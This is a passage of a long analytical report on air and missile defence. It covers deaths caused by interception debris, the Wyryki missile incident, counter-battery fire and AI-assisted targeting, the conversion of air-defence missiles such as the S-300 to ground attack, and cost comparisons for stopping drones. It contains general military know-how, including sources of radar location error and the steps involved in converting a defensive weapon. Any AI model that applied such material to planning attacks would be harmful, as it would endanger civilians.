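Israel reports higher interception rates. After the war with Iran in June 2025, its Defence Ministry reported rates of 86 percent for ballistic missiles and above 99 percent for drones. For Iron Dome, Israel usually counts only the rockets it tried to stop, so a rocket left to fall in open country does not lower the rate.

Officials have disagreed about how many missiles were fired and stopped even in one small attack. On 23 June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Qatar said that there were 19 missiles and that defenders had stopped 18. President Trump said that there were 14, and that defenders had stopped 13 and left one alone because it wasn't heading anywhere dangerous. The Pentagon later confirmed that one missile had hit the base.

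### People whom debris has hurt

In September 2026, debris from a Houthi drone that Saudi defenders intercepted killed a Yemeni in Taif province, injured a Saudi and a Pakistani, and damaged vehicles and buildings, according to the Associated Press' *Saudi civil defense says falling debris from intercepted Houthi drone kills 1* (2026). On 4 November, Russian drone debris set fire to the roof of a house in Kyiv, according to NV's *Falling Russian drone fragments spark multiple fires across Kyiv* (2026). When Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, the only person seriously injured was a seven-year-old Bedouin girl, who was struck by a falling missile fragment at her home in the Negev desert.

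Stray interceptors have also caused deaths. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. The Star's *Early findings show military drone fell in Poland, prosecutor says* (2025) calls it a stray Ukrainian missile, and Polish and NATO officials concluded that Ukraine had most likely fired it at incoming Russian missiles. In March 2018, falling metal killed an Egyptian man in Riyadh during a Houthi missile attack. Videos from that night showed one Saudi interceptor exploding soon after launch and another turning back towards the city, so it is unclear which side's missile killed him.

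Nobody keeps a reliable total of such cases. Investigators may not be able to tell debris from a direct hit, and officials have some reason to prefer the word "debris" because it implies that the defence worked. The weapons that get through do far more harm than debris. In July 2026 Russian attacks killed at least 377 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,129, according to an air war monitor that Kyiv Dialogue publishes with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. That total may well include some people killed by debris.

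### The house at Wyryki

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, Russian drones crossed into Poland, and Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off to stop them. An object tore through the roof of a house in the eastern village of Wyryki-Wola and damaged the bedroom. The retired couple who owned it were unhurt, and the husband said a drone had hit the house.

A week later the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, citing unnamed officials, blamed an AIM-120 missile from a Polish F-16. According to Meduza's summary of the story (2025), the missile's guidance had failed and its warhead had not exploded. Of this account, the official investigation confirmed only that an interceptor had hit the house. In September 2026 prosecutors in Lublin announced that tests had identified the missile as an AIM-9X, a smaller heat-seeking missile, which a Dutch F-35 had fired, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach,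 Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026). Its warhead had exploded, and hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) reports that the blast damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars but injured no one.

The prosecutors have not disclosed whether the missile missed or malfunctioned. Their spokesman told Rzeczpospolita that the answer might be in the classified part of the decision. The Polish news site Onet had reported that a technical fault made the missile turn downwards almost immediately after launch. Onet's sources thought it might have lost the target's radar signature, but that explanation fits poorly with a heat-seeking missile. The aircraft fired three missiles that night, and in April 2026 military police recovered a fragment, probably from one of them, in an orchard in another village, according to TVP Info.

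Human approval did not prevent this accident. Poland's operational commander gave the order, under procedures meant to protect populated areas, and a pilot fired. The failure happened after launch, when neither of them could do much about it. Roman Polko, a retired Polish general, told Rzeczpospolita that fighter aircraft and their missiles are not designed for shooting at drones. He added that drones left alone might have reached an arms factory or an apartment block in Lublin. Polish reports at the time described most of the drones as unarmed decoys. If the drones near Wyryki were unarmed, the most dangerous object over the village was the missile, which carried a warhead of about 9 kilograms, but the commander could not have known this in time.

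### When intercepting does more harm than good

A defender who intercepts a weapon over homes exchanges one risk for another, and simple arithmetic gives a sense of their size. Expected casualties equal the hazard area (the ground on which a person in the open would be hit) times the population density. Suppose that a warhead has a hazard area of 1,000 square metres, and that an interception instead produces 20 fragments with a hazard area of 5 square metres each. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors:

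warhead: 0.001 km² × 5,000 per km² = 5 casualties

fragments: 20 × 0.000005 km² × 5,000 per km² = 0.5 casualties

Interception prevents nine-tenths of the harm in this example, but only because the weapon would otherwise have landed in the city. The next table uses the same weapon and fragments but changes where they land, with farmland taken as having 50 people per square kilometre.

| Where the weapon would land | Where the fragments would land | Casualties without interception | Casualties with interception |
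|---|---|---|---|
| City | City | 5 | 0.5 |
| City | Farmland | 5 | 0.005 |
| Farmland | City | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Empty field | City | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, shooting the weapon down over the city hurts more people than leaving it alone. The second row shows the advantage of intercepting the weapon before it reaches the city.

Defenders seldom know exactly where a weapon will land, so they have to weigh probabilities. Suppose a weapon that lands in the city causes 5 casualties on average, debris from intercepting it over the city causes 0.5, and a weapon that misses the city falls in an empty field. Interception then reduces expected harm whenever the weapon has more than a 10 percent chance of landing in the city. The threshold rises if interception sometimes fails to destroy the warhead. If one intercepted weapon in five still explodes on the ground in the city, the expected harm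 from intercepting is 1.4 casualties and the threshold is 28 percent. An unarmed decoy that is left alone does only the harm of a falling airframe.

Assuming that everyone is outdoors probably makes interception look worse than it is, because a roof stops many small fragments but gives little protection against a warhead that can bring down part of a building. Heavy pieces such as an engine can still go through a roof, and at Wyryki an entire missile did.

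Iron Dome makes this comparison automatically. Once a rocket's motor burns out, gravity and air resistance largely determine the rest of its path, so a few seconds of radar tracking are enough to predict where it will land. In May 2023, by the Israeli military's count, militants in Gaza fired about 1,470 rockets, of which about 1,140 crossed into Israel. Iron Dome shot down about 440, and the military still reported a success rate of around 95 percent, because most of the others were heading for open ground.

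Choosing the right rockets to intercept depends on an accurate map of the places to protect. In July 2014 a rocket from Gaza killed a Bedouin man in a Negev village that the Israeli state does not recognise. Rights groups argued that the army treated such villages as open ground and left them undefended. A person has to decide which places the software will protect, and an error in that decision affects every later rocket.

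The method also works poorly against drones. A Shahed can turn at any point, so the defender cannot tell from its heading where it will come down. The defender can ignore a rocket bound for a field with some confidence, but not a Shahed flying over one.

### Who is responsible for the debris

Firing an interceptor counts as an attack under IHL, so the rules on proportionality and precautions apply to it. The defender's duty to protect civilians under its control may also call for warnings and shelters. A defender may break these rules if it could have shot a drone down over a river but waited until the drone was over apartment blocks. If it fires with reasonable care, it does not break them merely because a fragment kills someone.

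Lawyers disagree about whether the proportionality rule protects a defender's own citizens, since the law of war deals mainly with how each side treats the other's people. Human rights law gives those citizens some protection by requiring states to plan operations in ways that limit the danger to life.

An attacker who aims at civilians, or fires without regard to what the weapon will hit, breaks the law at launch. It makes sense to hold that attacker responsible for debris too, because the interception was a response to the unlawful attack. Responsibility is harder to assign when a drone is aimed at a lawful target, such as an air base near a city, and defenders shoot it down over homes. One view is that the attacker must count the expected harm to people there, because anyone who sends weapons through defended airspace expects interceptions. The opposing view is that the defender's shot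 is an independent decision for which only the defender is responsible. Nijs's argument that the launching side need not count deaths from jamming supports the second view.

The first view seems stronger when the attacker knows about the defences and chooses a route over a city. The attacker cannot predict where each drone will fall, but proportionality concerns expected harm, which can be estimated without knowing the exact location. The main objection is that a defender could then make its bases legally harder to attack by placing air defences among homes. Under IHL, defenders already have a duty to avoid putting military objectives in densely populated areas, although it is weaker than the ban on using civilians as shields. If both sides must count expected harm to the same residents, each also has a reason to avoid fighting above them.

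Who must pay for the damage is a separate question from whether anyone broke the rules of attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations commission that handled claims against Iraq accepted claims for losses from military operations by either side, because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had caused the war. By the same reasoning, Russia would owe compensation for damage that Ukrainian interceptors do in Ukraine, and possibly in Poland. NATO's secretary general said in 2022 that Russia bore ultimate responsibility for the Przewodów explosion, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk said much the same about Wyryki. These were political statements, and no court has tested them. Nearly two years after the Przewodów explosion, a Polish deputy justice minister was still answering a member of parliament's question about who was responsible (Myrcha, 2024).

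Prosecutors ended the Wyryki investigation without charges. They concluded that the commander and pilots had acted within their legal powers, and called the damage an "unavoidable collateral consequence" of a rapid response. They also closed the inquiry into the drones because they could not identify who had directed the attack, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). Both decisions concern criminal guilt, so they leave open which government should pay for the house.

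## Counter-battery fire: finding and striking the guns

An interceptor can stop a shell, but the gun that fired it can fire again seconds later. Counter-battery fire, which the US Army calls counterfire, aims at the gun. Its purpose is defensive and its target is a weapon, but there are soldiers around the gun and civilians may live next to it.

### From a shell in the air to a point on the map

A weapon-locating radar watches a band of sky just above the horizon. When a shell rises through the band, the radar measures its position repeatedly for a few seconds. An unguided shell follows a predictable path, like the rockets that Iron Dome tracks, so software can extend the measured path forwards to where the shell will land and backwards to the gun that fired it. The radar can pass the gun's position to friendly artillery before the shell lands, according to *Firefinder Radars*, a US Army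 history page.

Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer and law student, describes the remaining steps in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). A staff cell checks the reported location and makes sure no friendly aircraft are in the way. A fire direction centre calculates how to aim, and the guns fire. Artillery can also strike guns that have not yet fired. In that case, it relies on other intelligence and usually has more time to plan.

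Microphones can find guns too. The sound of a shot reaches each microphone in a group at a slightly different moment, and these differences give the direction of the gun. Directions from separate groups cross near the gun, as New Atlas explains. The microphones transmit nothing, so they are harder to find than a radar. British acoustic locators have worked for more than 30,000 hours in Ukraine and can detect artillery up to 25 kilometres away in favourable conditions, according to 24 Канал's *Знаходить гармати за звуком* (2026). But sound takes about 74 seconds to travel that far, roughly as long as a shell, so microphones near the target may pick up a distant gun only as its shell lands.

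### Where the error comes from

To find where a shell's path began, the software has to know the height of the ground there. A 2015 U.S. Army manual gives the example of a gun at 1,500 feet when the software assumes 1,000. The resulting error on the map is roughly:

position error = height error ÷ tangent of the shell's climb angle

The 500-foot (about 150-metre) difference moves the reported position by about 150 metres if the shell climbs at 45 degrees, but by about 420 metres if it climbs at 20 degrees. A good digital terrain map removes most of this error.

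An acoustic bearing that is wrong by one degree misses the gun by 175 metres at 10 kilometres and by 436 metres at 25 kilometres. Radar measures direction more precisely, but hills and the curve of the Earth hide more of a distant shell's early path, so the software must extrapolate further back to find the gun. According to the Army's manual, the acoustic system of the time was too imprecise for aiming artillery and was used to help direct radars. *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), from NSATU, NATO's assistance and training command for Ukraine, reports that newer Ukrainian sensors locate guns up to 25 kilometres away, but gives no figure for their accuracy. It also says that decoys can fool them.

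A radar's average accuracy can hide the large errors that matter most to civilians. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found that the location errors of the US Army's Q-53 radar were skewed, which usually means many small errors and a few very large ones.

Software can also introduce errors when it combines detections. The radars described in the Army's manual average detections within 200 metres of each other into one position, unless the operator switches this off. If two launchers fired from opposite sides of a farmhouse, the averaged position could fall on the farmhouse.

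A radar may also report a gun that does not exist. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, examined the Q-53 in Arizona in June 2015. According to its *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015), the radar located most weapons accurately, and two of its modes stayed within the Army's limit of one false target per 12 hours. The short-range mode averaged 6.6 per 12 hours, and one radar reported 23 in 1.8 hours. Operators could not tell the false targets from real ones, and DOT&E warned that units might fire at places with no enemy in them. The radar also struggled with mortars firing together, because it could mistake several bombs for one large object, such as an aircraft. DOT&E's later assessment, *AN/TPQ-53*, reports better results from preliminary tests of an upgraded version.

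Even if radar locates a gun exactly, it shows where the gun was when it fired, but not whether it is still there or whether people live nearby. A truck-mounted gun that drives away at 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a kilometre after three minutes, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After ten minutes the area is about 35 square kilometres.

### How AI shortens the delay

Ezekannagha estimates that a rocket takes about one minute to reach a target 50 kilometres away, and that checking, approval and sending the order take another one or two minutes at best. Software cannot shorten the flight, so it can only save time in the other steps.

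Reported strike times in Ukraine vary widely. Coordinating a strike by hand used to take 15 to 20 minutes or longer, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, which covers an earlier phase of the war, reports that Russian artillery needed three minutes at best and 30 in other cases. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) cites Ukrainian soldiers who remembered delays of nearly three hours in 2022.

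RUSI attributes the fast, accurate Russian strikes to using radar and drones together, which does not necessarily require AI. A shell takes 75 seconds to fly 25 kilometres, so a three-minute strike is already close to the physical limit. AI may therefore speed up slow strikes more than the fastest ones.

Three American systems are each meant to shorten a different delay. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and ranks possible targets in a queue. TITAN, an army ground station, can combine a radar position with other intelligence and recommend a strike. ASTARTE predicts where aircraft will be, so that staff can clear the airspace sooner. None of them fires a weapon. According to the Lieber Institute, a unit using Maven in one exercise, with about 20 targeting staff, was as efficient as an American targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The smaller staff also leaves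 far fewer people to notice a mistake.

Ukraine uses AI mainly to search drone video. Its software identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment, the ministry reports, and takes 2.2 seconds on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*. Neither source reports how often the software mistakes other objects, such as tractors, for guns. The 2.2 seconds covers only detection, so it cannot be compared with the 15 to 20 minutes a whole strike takes. The ministry says a person still makes the final decision to strike.

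According to Ezekannagha, the main limits on speed are checking the target and clearing the airspace. Both steps protect people. Software that can, within a second, compare a radar position with a map of schools is an improvement on a tired officer with a paper list. But if the software only sends unchecked positions to the guns faster, shells are more likely to land before anyone notices an error.

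### A gun has a crew

A towed howitzer, a long-range gun, typically needs a crew of seven or eight, and shells that burst close enough to wreck it will probably kill some of them. Counter-battery fire fails every part of the American definition of a non-lethal weapon because it works by blast and fragments, its effects are permanent, and it does not minimise deaths.

"Materiel target" covers both a drone with nobody aboard and a howitzer that cannot fire without a crew beside it. Because the crew are combatants, a strike could kill eight of them and still count as causing no incidental harm in the proportionality assessment.

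How many people die depends heavily on the weapon. Early in the war, Russian forces used radar to find Ukrainian guns, then covered their positions with rockets. Later they relied more on the Lancet, a small drone that carries a camera and explodes on its target. The pro-Russian website LostArmour counted just over 1,800 Lancet strikes in 2024, about 1,300 of them on artillery, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans. Ukrainian crews often hear a Lancet coming and run, RUSI reports.

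Precise drones might also reduce shelling in general. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found that Russian shelling tended to fall in the weeks after Lancet strikes increased, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

### A launcher beside a house

A hypothetical rocket launcher fires from a yard 60 metres from a house with 20 people inside. The house covers 200 square metres. In this example, a shell that hits the house kills or injures ten people, and a shell that lands within 10 metres of the launcher destroys it. The table assumes that shells scatter around the aim point in a bell curve, equally in all directions, and that one shell's error does not affect another's.

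| Strike | Half the shells land within | Chance of destroying the launcher | Chance of hitting the house | Civilian casualties per launcher destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 unguided shells | 100 m | 15% | 8% | about 5 |
| 24 unguided shells, with a 50% chance that the launcher has left | 100 m | 8% | 8% | about 10 |
| One guided shell aimed at the radar position | 60 m | 2% | 0.6% | about 3 |
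| One guided shell aimed at a position a drone has confirmed | 5 m | 94% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The guided shells in the third and fourth rows are equally accurate, but the one in the third row is aimed at a position that may be wrong. Most of the improvement comes from the drone's picture. The Army's manual recommends using drones to confirm or reject what a radar finds, and software that automatically sends one to look could make that practical in the minutes available.

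IHL sets no acceptable number of civilian casualties per launcher, so the proportionality judgement depends on the military advantage of destroying a particular launcher at that moment. If it is about to fire on troops crossing a bridge, the advantage is large. If it has fired all its rockets and is driving away, destroying it still prevents later attacks but is no longer urgent.

Under the precautions rule, the barrage would be hard to justify in either case if a drone and a guided shell were available. A commander with neither could let the launcher go, at the risk of another salvo. A commander with only a drone could follow the launcher and strike it on an empty road. An enemy who parks a launcher beside a house may be breaking the law, but the attacker must still take the people inside into account.

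The table leaves out some dangers. Even a perfectly accurate strike could set off rockets still on the launcher and hurt people in the house. If the rockets were on a timer, the crew may have left long before the launch, as the online encyclopaedia EncycloSearch points out. Return fire would then endanger the residents to destroy an empty launcher.

The law also allows for how little time the commander has. In the second part of the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, Ezekannagha argues that commanders may rely on incomplete information when responding to incoming fire if they assess it in good faith. She adds that AI can raise the standard by making more information available, and asks whether a commander who ignores such a system still acts in good faith. Her argument is persuasive in the example, since a commander who could have seen the house on a screen can hardly claim not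 to have known about it.

Ezekannagha sees the greatest legal risk in commanders who accept a recommendation as though the software had already settled proportionality. General Murray of the US Army raised the problem of making legal judgements at this speed at a conference, and neither he nor the speakers after him had an answer, according to Breaking Defense (2021). Ezekannagha proposes doing much of the work beforehand. Units would regularly check their lists of protected sites, control who may change the software's limits, and make sure that operators can edit or override any proposed strike. However, the lists would still miss recent changes, such as a family moving into a house since the last check.

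### Less harmful options

Shooting down the shells protects people without striking the gun or its crew. The Q-53 already supplies data for both this and counter-battery fire, according to DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar*. But interceptors protect a limited area, such as a base, and the gun can keep firing until the interceptors run out. Russian forces fired about 45,000 rounds a day in the summer of 2024, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, far more than any defence could intercept.

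Jamming the drone that watches where shells land makes it harder for gunners to correct their aim, but it does not stop them firing. Gunners with accurate coordinates, weather data and well-calibrated guns may need few corrections anyway. If they do need them, losing the drone could increase the danger to civilians. Gunners who cannot see their target have reason to go back to shelling whole areas, as in Soviet tables that, according to RUSI, prescribed 600 howitzer shells to cover infantry spread over 33 hectares. Jamming is therefore safer over open fields than beside a town.

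Warnings use the radar's prediction of where a shell will land. When the gun is 25 kilometres away, people have a little over a minute at most, which is enough to reach a nearby shelter but not to leave the district. Moving residents away from a front line beforehand protects them much better, though some cannot or will not go. Warning people who live near an enemy launcher is harder, because the crew receives the warning too. IHL requires advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and they often will not when a launcher leaves within minutes.

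Another option is to strike the gun when its crew is away, which is the closest that counter-battery fire comes to being non-lethal. Ukrainian crews began leaving their guns after firing to avoid Lancets, so a drone operator who waits may find one unattended. However, a Lancet's small warhead may not destroy a howitzer. One Ukrainian officer told RUSI that he had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times, although it still worked. Waiting also gives the crew time to fire again, and trained gunners can be harder to replace than a gun. A commander therefore has military reasons to strike while the crew is there and, on the usual reading of IHL, no duty to wait until they leave.

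## How defence can serve attack

Counter-battery fire protects troops by attacking the people shelling them, so it is both defence and attack. Jammers, lasers and interceptors can serve an attack too, though they seem easier to separate from it because crews normally use them only when a weapon is already on its way. Their owner can aim them at something other than incoming weapons, or can use them as designed and attack under their protection, with less to fear from the enemy's reply.

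### Five things an owner may have to change

| Change | What it involves | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | New labels for the classifier, or ground coordinates instead of a radar track | Easy if the weapon accepts coordinates; slower if its sensors cannot pick out the new target |
| Engagement rule | Permission to fire at something that is not approaching | A setting or an order |
| Warhead | A charge that suits the new target | Often unnecessary against people, cars and light buildings; factory work for concrete |
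| Location | Moving the launcher within range | Hours or days for a vehicle; rebuilding for a fixed site |
| Authority | A commander's approval for the new use | As quick as an order, unless law or politics prevents it |

Changing the rule, the location or the authority usually needs no engineering. Changing the target list or the warhead may need some, mostly when the target is small, moving or armoured. An apartment block is large, fixed and unarmoured, so a crude conversion may be good enough to hit a city but useless against a bunker.

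### Air-defence missiles fired at cities

The best-documented case is Russia's firing of S-300 missiles at Ukrainian towns near the front, which began in 2022. These missiles, like those of the S-400, are designed to destroy aircraft and other missiles in the air. On 30 September 2022 Russia launched 16 S-300 missiles at Zaporizhzhia and its outskirts. Four hit a car market and a convoy of civilian vehicles, killing 32 people, according to EMPR.media's *Russia’s S-400 Arsenal*.

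Russian crews had already practised this method in May 2011, when three regiments fired five S-300 missiles at ground targets on a test range and, by the military's account, hit with all of them. Earlier still, the US Navy's Talos, a large ship-launched air-defence missile, had a secondary role against land and sea targets, although it used a nuclear warhead for that, according to The War Zone's *Russia Now Firing S-300 Surface-To-Air Missiles At Land Targets In Ukraine*.

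To hit ground targets with S-300 air-defence missiles, Russia needed new orders, launchers near the border or the front, and coordinates instead of an aircraft to follow. A ground radar can correct the missile's course only while the missile is above the radar's horizon, so on a long flight the missile finishes on its inertial sensors and lands somewhere near the aim point. According to Forces News' *Why is Russia using surface-to-air missiles to hit ground targets?*, RUSI researcher Sidharth Kaushal mentioned reports that Russia had also added satellite guidance to some S-300 missiles. The exact guidance methods remain secret, and nobody has published a reliable figure for accuracy.

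Russia apparently did not change the warheads, which weigh roughly 130 to 180 kilograms and throw out fragments but cannot pierce concrete. Britain's Defence Ministry judged that such missiles were unlikely to penetrate hardened structures and had a high chance of missing and causing civilian casualties, according to Ukrinform's *UK's Defence Ministry*. The warhead therefore reduced the missile's military value far more than its danger to people in the street.

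The British ministry attributed the practice to critical shortages of proper ground-attack missiles. Kaushal called that explanation premature and suggested that a commander might simply have used whatever launcher was in position. Later events support him at least in part, because Russia has since built a production line that converts retired air-defence missiles into a model called the RM-48U. *Russia can launch up to 100 ballistic missiles against Ukraine per month* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence expects Russia to produce more than 480 RM-48Us in 2026, up from more than 200 in 2025, along with up to 700 Iskanders and up to 60 Kinzhals. If that forecast is right, almost two in five of Russia's new ballistic missiles will be converted defensive ones.

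Ukraine also fired old air-defence missiles at ground targets, especially early in the war, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia more than doubles production of converted SAMs*. Conversion appeals to any army with too many of one weapon and too few of another.

The practice also makes it harder to warn people of an attack. When a radar detects an S-400 launch, the defenders must work out whether the missile is climbing towards an aircraft or heading for a city, and a flight of 200 kilometres takes only a few minutes. According to EMPR.media, Ukraine's warning system could not always alert people in time during a strike on the Kyiv region in January 2023.

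### Ship guns, interceptor drones and jammers

The Phalanx gun still defends ships, but it can now engage more kinds of target. A later version has an electro-optic sensor, in effect a stabilised camera, that lets it engage small, fast boats as well as missiles and aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes a further upgrade, with new radar parts and a software "surface mode", in kits that cost just under a million dollars each, which is cheap for a warship.

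The gun still defends the ship, and its shells reach only a few kilometres, so it could not bombard a distant town. But unlike a sea-skimming missile, a boat has people aboard and can be a fishing boat mistaken for an attacker. The Navy keeps an operator in control when the gun engages boats. This is a sensible rule change now that the gun's targets include boats, but it would be easy to reverse.

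Interceptor drones should be among the easiest systems to convert to attack, because a pilot who can ram a Shahed can also fly into a truck. Many Ukrainian pilots still steer by hand because the AI features sometimes fail, a drone commander with the call sign Phoenix told Military Times (C4ISRNET, 2026). Yet there is little public evidence that crews use interceptors to attack vehicles or people. Phoenix said that strike drones account for 60 to 70 percent of confirmed hits on Russian equipment and personnel, and interceptors for most of the rest. But "equipment" may include drones in flight, in which case the interceptors' share is not evidence of attacks on ground targets.

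Price is the most likely reason for the lack of cases. An interceptor costs several thousand dollars, while the simple quadcopters that both armies fly into vehicles cost several hundred. An army with a cheaper weapon for the job has no reason to convert a more expensive one, so the lack of conversions is weak evidence of how difficult they would be.

Jamming can support an attack without any conversion. In June 2025 American F-35s entered Iranian airspace first, ahead of the B-2 bombers that struck Iran's nuclear sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Confirms SEAD Role of F-35s in Midnight Hammer* reports that the F-35s used electronic warfare, among other means, to suppress the air defences. The fighter escorts also launched about 30 munitions at Iranian missile systems, so the public record does not show how much the jamming contributed by itself. Forecast International's *A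 Multi-Billion Dollar “Ghost” and the Rise of Electronic Attack* (2026) reports that in 2026 the US Navy's Growler, an aircraft built for electronic attack, flew in the operation against Venezuela and in the war with Iran.

Unlike a Growler, a counter-drone jammer on a truck cannot blind an air-defence radar hundreds of kilometres away, but it can drive forward with an assault and protect the attackers from drones. Anti-aircraft missiles protected Egypt's army in the same way in 1973, when it crossed the Suez Canal and attacked Israeli forces.

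### Safeguards against conversion

Some limits on offensive use are built into the hardware. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could fire at a pursuer but not start a fight. Short range has a similar effect. The older S-300 missiles fell mostly on places near the front or the Russian border, and only the newer, longer-range type reached Kyiv. The range limit therefore protected distant cities for a time, but not Zaporizhzhia, which is close to the front.

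A short-range defence is even less useful for attack if it is fixed in place, because its owner cannot drive it to the border. Military experts at an interwar disarmament conference accepted this reasoning when they classed weapons that could not move under their own power as useful only for defending a state's territory. But an enemy can find and destroy a fixed site, so modern air-defence crews move often, and few armies at war would give up that mobility to reassure a neighbour.

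Limiting a system to low-energy effects is probably the most reliable physical safeguard. Even if the owner changes the target list, a net that tangles a quadcopter does little to a truck or a soldier, and a low-power jammer cannot injure anyone directly. Lasers that burn drones lack this safeguard, since their beams can damage eyes at long range. An army can still use nets and jammers to shield its advance.

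Software locks offer limited protection against converting a defensive weapon for attack. An engineer can make a weapon's computer run only programs with a valid cryptographic signature, a code that requires a secret key to produce. This stops a thief or a careless soldier from installing a new target list, but it does not stop whoever holds the key, and an army that buys a weapon for its own use will usually want the key. Signed software could restrain a foreign buyer if the seller kept the key, but there is no well-documented case in which it has prevented a conversion. Some companies also promise to sell only for defence, but that promise limits sales only as long as they keep it.

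A dispute over an American missile-defence base in Romania shows that a software limit does little to reassure a rival. The base uses a version of a launcher that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships, and Russia complained that the United States could use it to attack. The United States answered that the base lacked the software, fire-control equipment and other support needed for Tomahawks, but Russia had no way to check. In August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty that banned such ground-launched missiles ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from the same family of launcher, mounted on a trailer. The test showed that the launcher itself could fire Tomahawks from land, though not that anyone had altered the Romanian base.

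Inspection could settle such doubts. In early 2022 the United States offered to discuss letting Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the Romanian base and its Polish counterpart, in return for similar access to two Russian bases. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and nothing came of the offer.

The strongest evidence for inspection comes from the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles. It barred both sides from giving ordinary air-defence missiles or radars the ability to stop strategic missiles, or testing them in that role. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a radar deep inland could help to guide interceptors. Each side would use its own satellites and other means to check compliance,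 and neither could interfere with the other's.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. Satellites could detect a building of that size but could not inspect a missile's software, which explains why the treaty banned tests as well as capabilities. A treaty on today's air defences could do the same. The 2011 exercise, in which Russian crews fired at ground targets, was visible evidence of conversion eleven years before Zaporizhzhia.

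Organisational barriers between offensive and defensive systems are getting lower in the United States. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has put unmanned systems of both kinds under a single manager. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth also plans to establish that command by October 2027 to speed the adoption of autonomous systems across all the forces. Shared management is efficient, and it does not show that anyone intends to convert defensive systems for attack, but it leaves fewer officials responsible for keeping a defensive programme defensive.

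### The security dilemma

Even a defensive system that nobody could convert for attack may alarm a neighbour. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister said that once his country had fortified its western border, the states of Central Europe would realise that France could no longer enter Germany, and would change their foreign policies. The forts could not move, but they would make it safer for Germany to threaten countries in the east. Within three years it had taken over Austria and much of Czechoslovakia.

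In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. They arm in response, and everyone may end up in more danger, even if no one wanted to attack. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables.

The balance between attack and defence affects both arms races and the risk of war. If states can offset each dollar a rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of defence, each can match a build-up with a smaller one of its own, and an arms race subsides. If striking first gives a military advantage, a crisis can turn into war between states that would both have preferred peace.

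The other variable is whether states can tell defensive weapons and postures from offensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can arm without frightening each other, an aggressor reveals its intentions by what it buys, and governments can agree to ban weapons that are mainly useful for attack. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
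|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Arms races, and strong pressure to strike first | A dilemma remains, but states can be fairly secure at the same time |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | Aggression is possible, but preparations give warning | The most stable case |

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as which one does. Before 1914 European leaders thought that attack had the advantage, so once war seemed likely each side hurried to move first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, and attacks led to terrible loss of life.

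Jervis argued that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is clear in some cases, though doubtful in many. He quoted diplomats of the 1930s who thought it hopeless, including the Spaniard Salvador de Madariaga, who said a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it one was looking at. For Jervis, a weapon that can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory is close to purely defensive. A short-range interceptor drone over a Ukrainian city fits that description well. An S-400 battery fits it poorly, because its missiles can cover an advance and can also strike targets on the ground.

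### What it costs to stop a drone

Current prices give a rough measure of whether drones or the defences against them have the advantage. C4ISRNET reports that a Patriot missile costs more than 3 million dollars, a NASAMS air-defence missile slightly over 1 million, a Ukrainian interceptor drone 3,000 to 5,000, and a Shahed as little as 35,000. The calculations in the table use 4,000 dollars for the interceptor and assume, generously, that the Patriot and NASAMS missiles never miss.

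| Weapon | Price per shot | Shots that succeed | Cost per Shahed stopped | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3,000,000 | 100% | $3,000,000 | 86 times as much |
| NASAMS missile | $1,000,000 | 100% | $1,000,000 | 29 times as much |
| Interceptor drone | $4,000 | 60% | $6,700 | About a fifth |
| Interceptor drone | $4,000 | 24% | $16,700 | About half |

The 60 percent is the lower bound of the average success rate that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy gave. The 24 percent comes from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, who reported about 6,300 interceptor flights and more than 1,500 drones destroyed in February 2026. Using the 24 percent rate probably overstates the cost of destroying a Shahed, because pilots can often bring back unused interceptors. Destroying a Shahed costs less than the Shahed itself as long as interceptors succeed more than about 11 percent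 of the time. Euromaidan Press' *A low-tech transport plane firing high-tech interceptor drones is Ukraine’s newest Shahed-hunter* puts the Shahed at 50,000 dollars and the interceptor at about 3,000, which favours the defence further.

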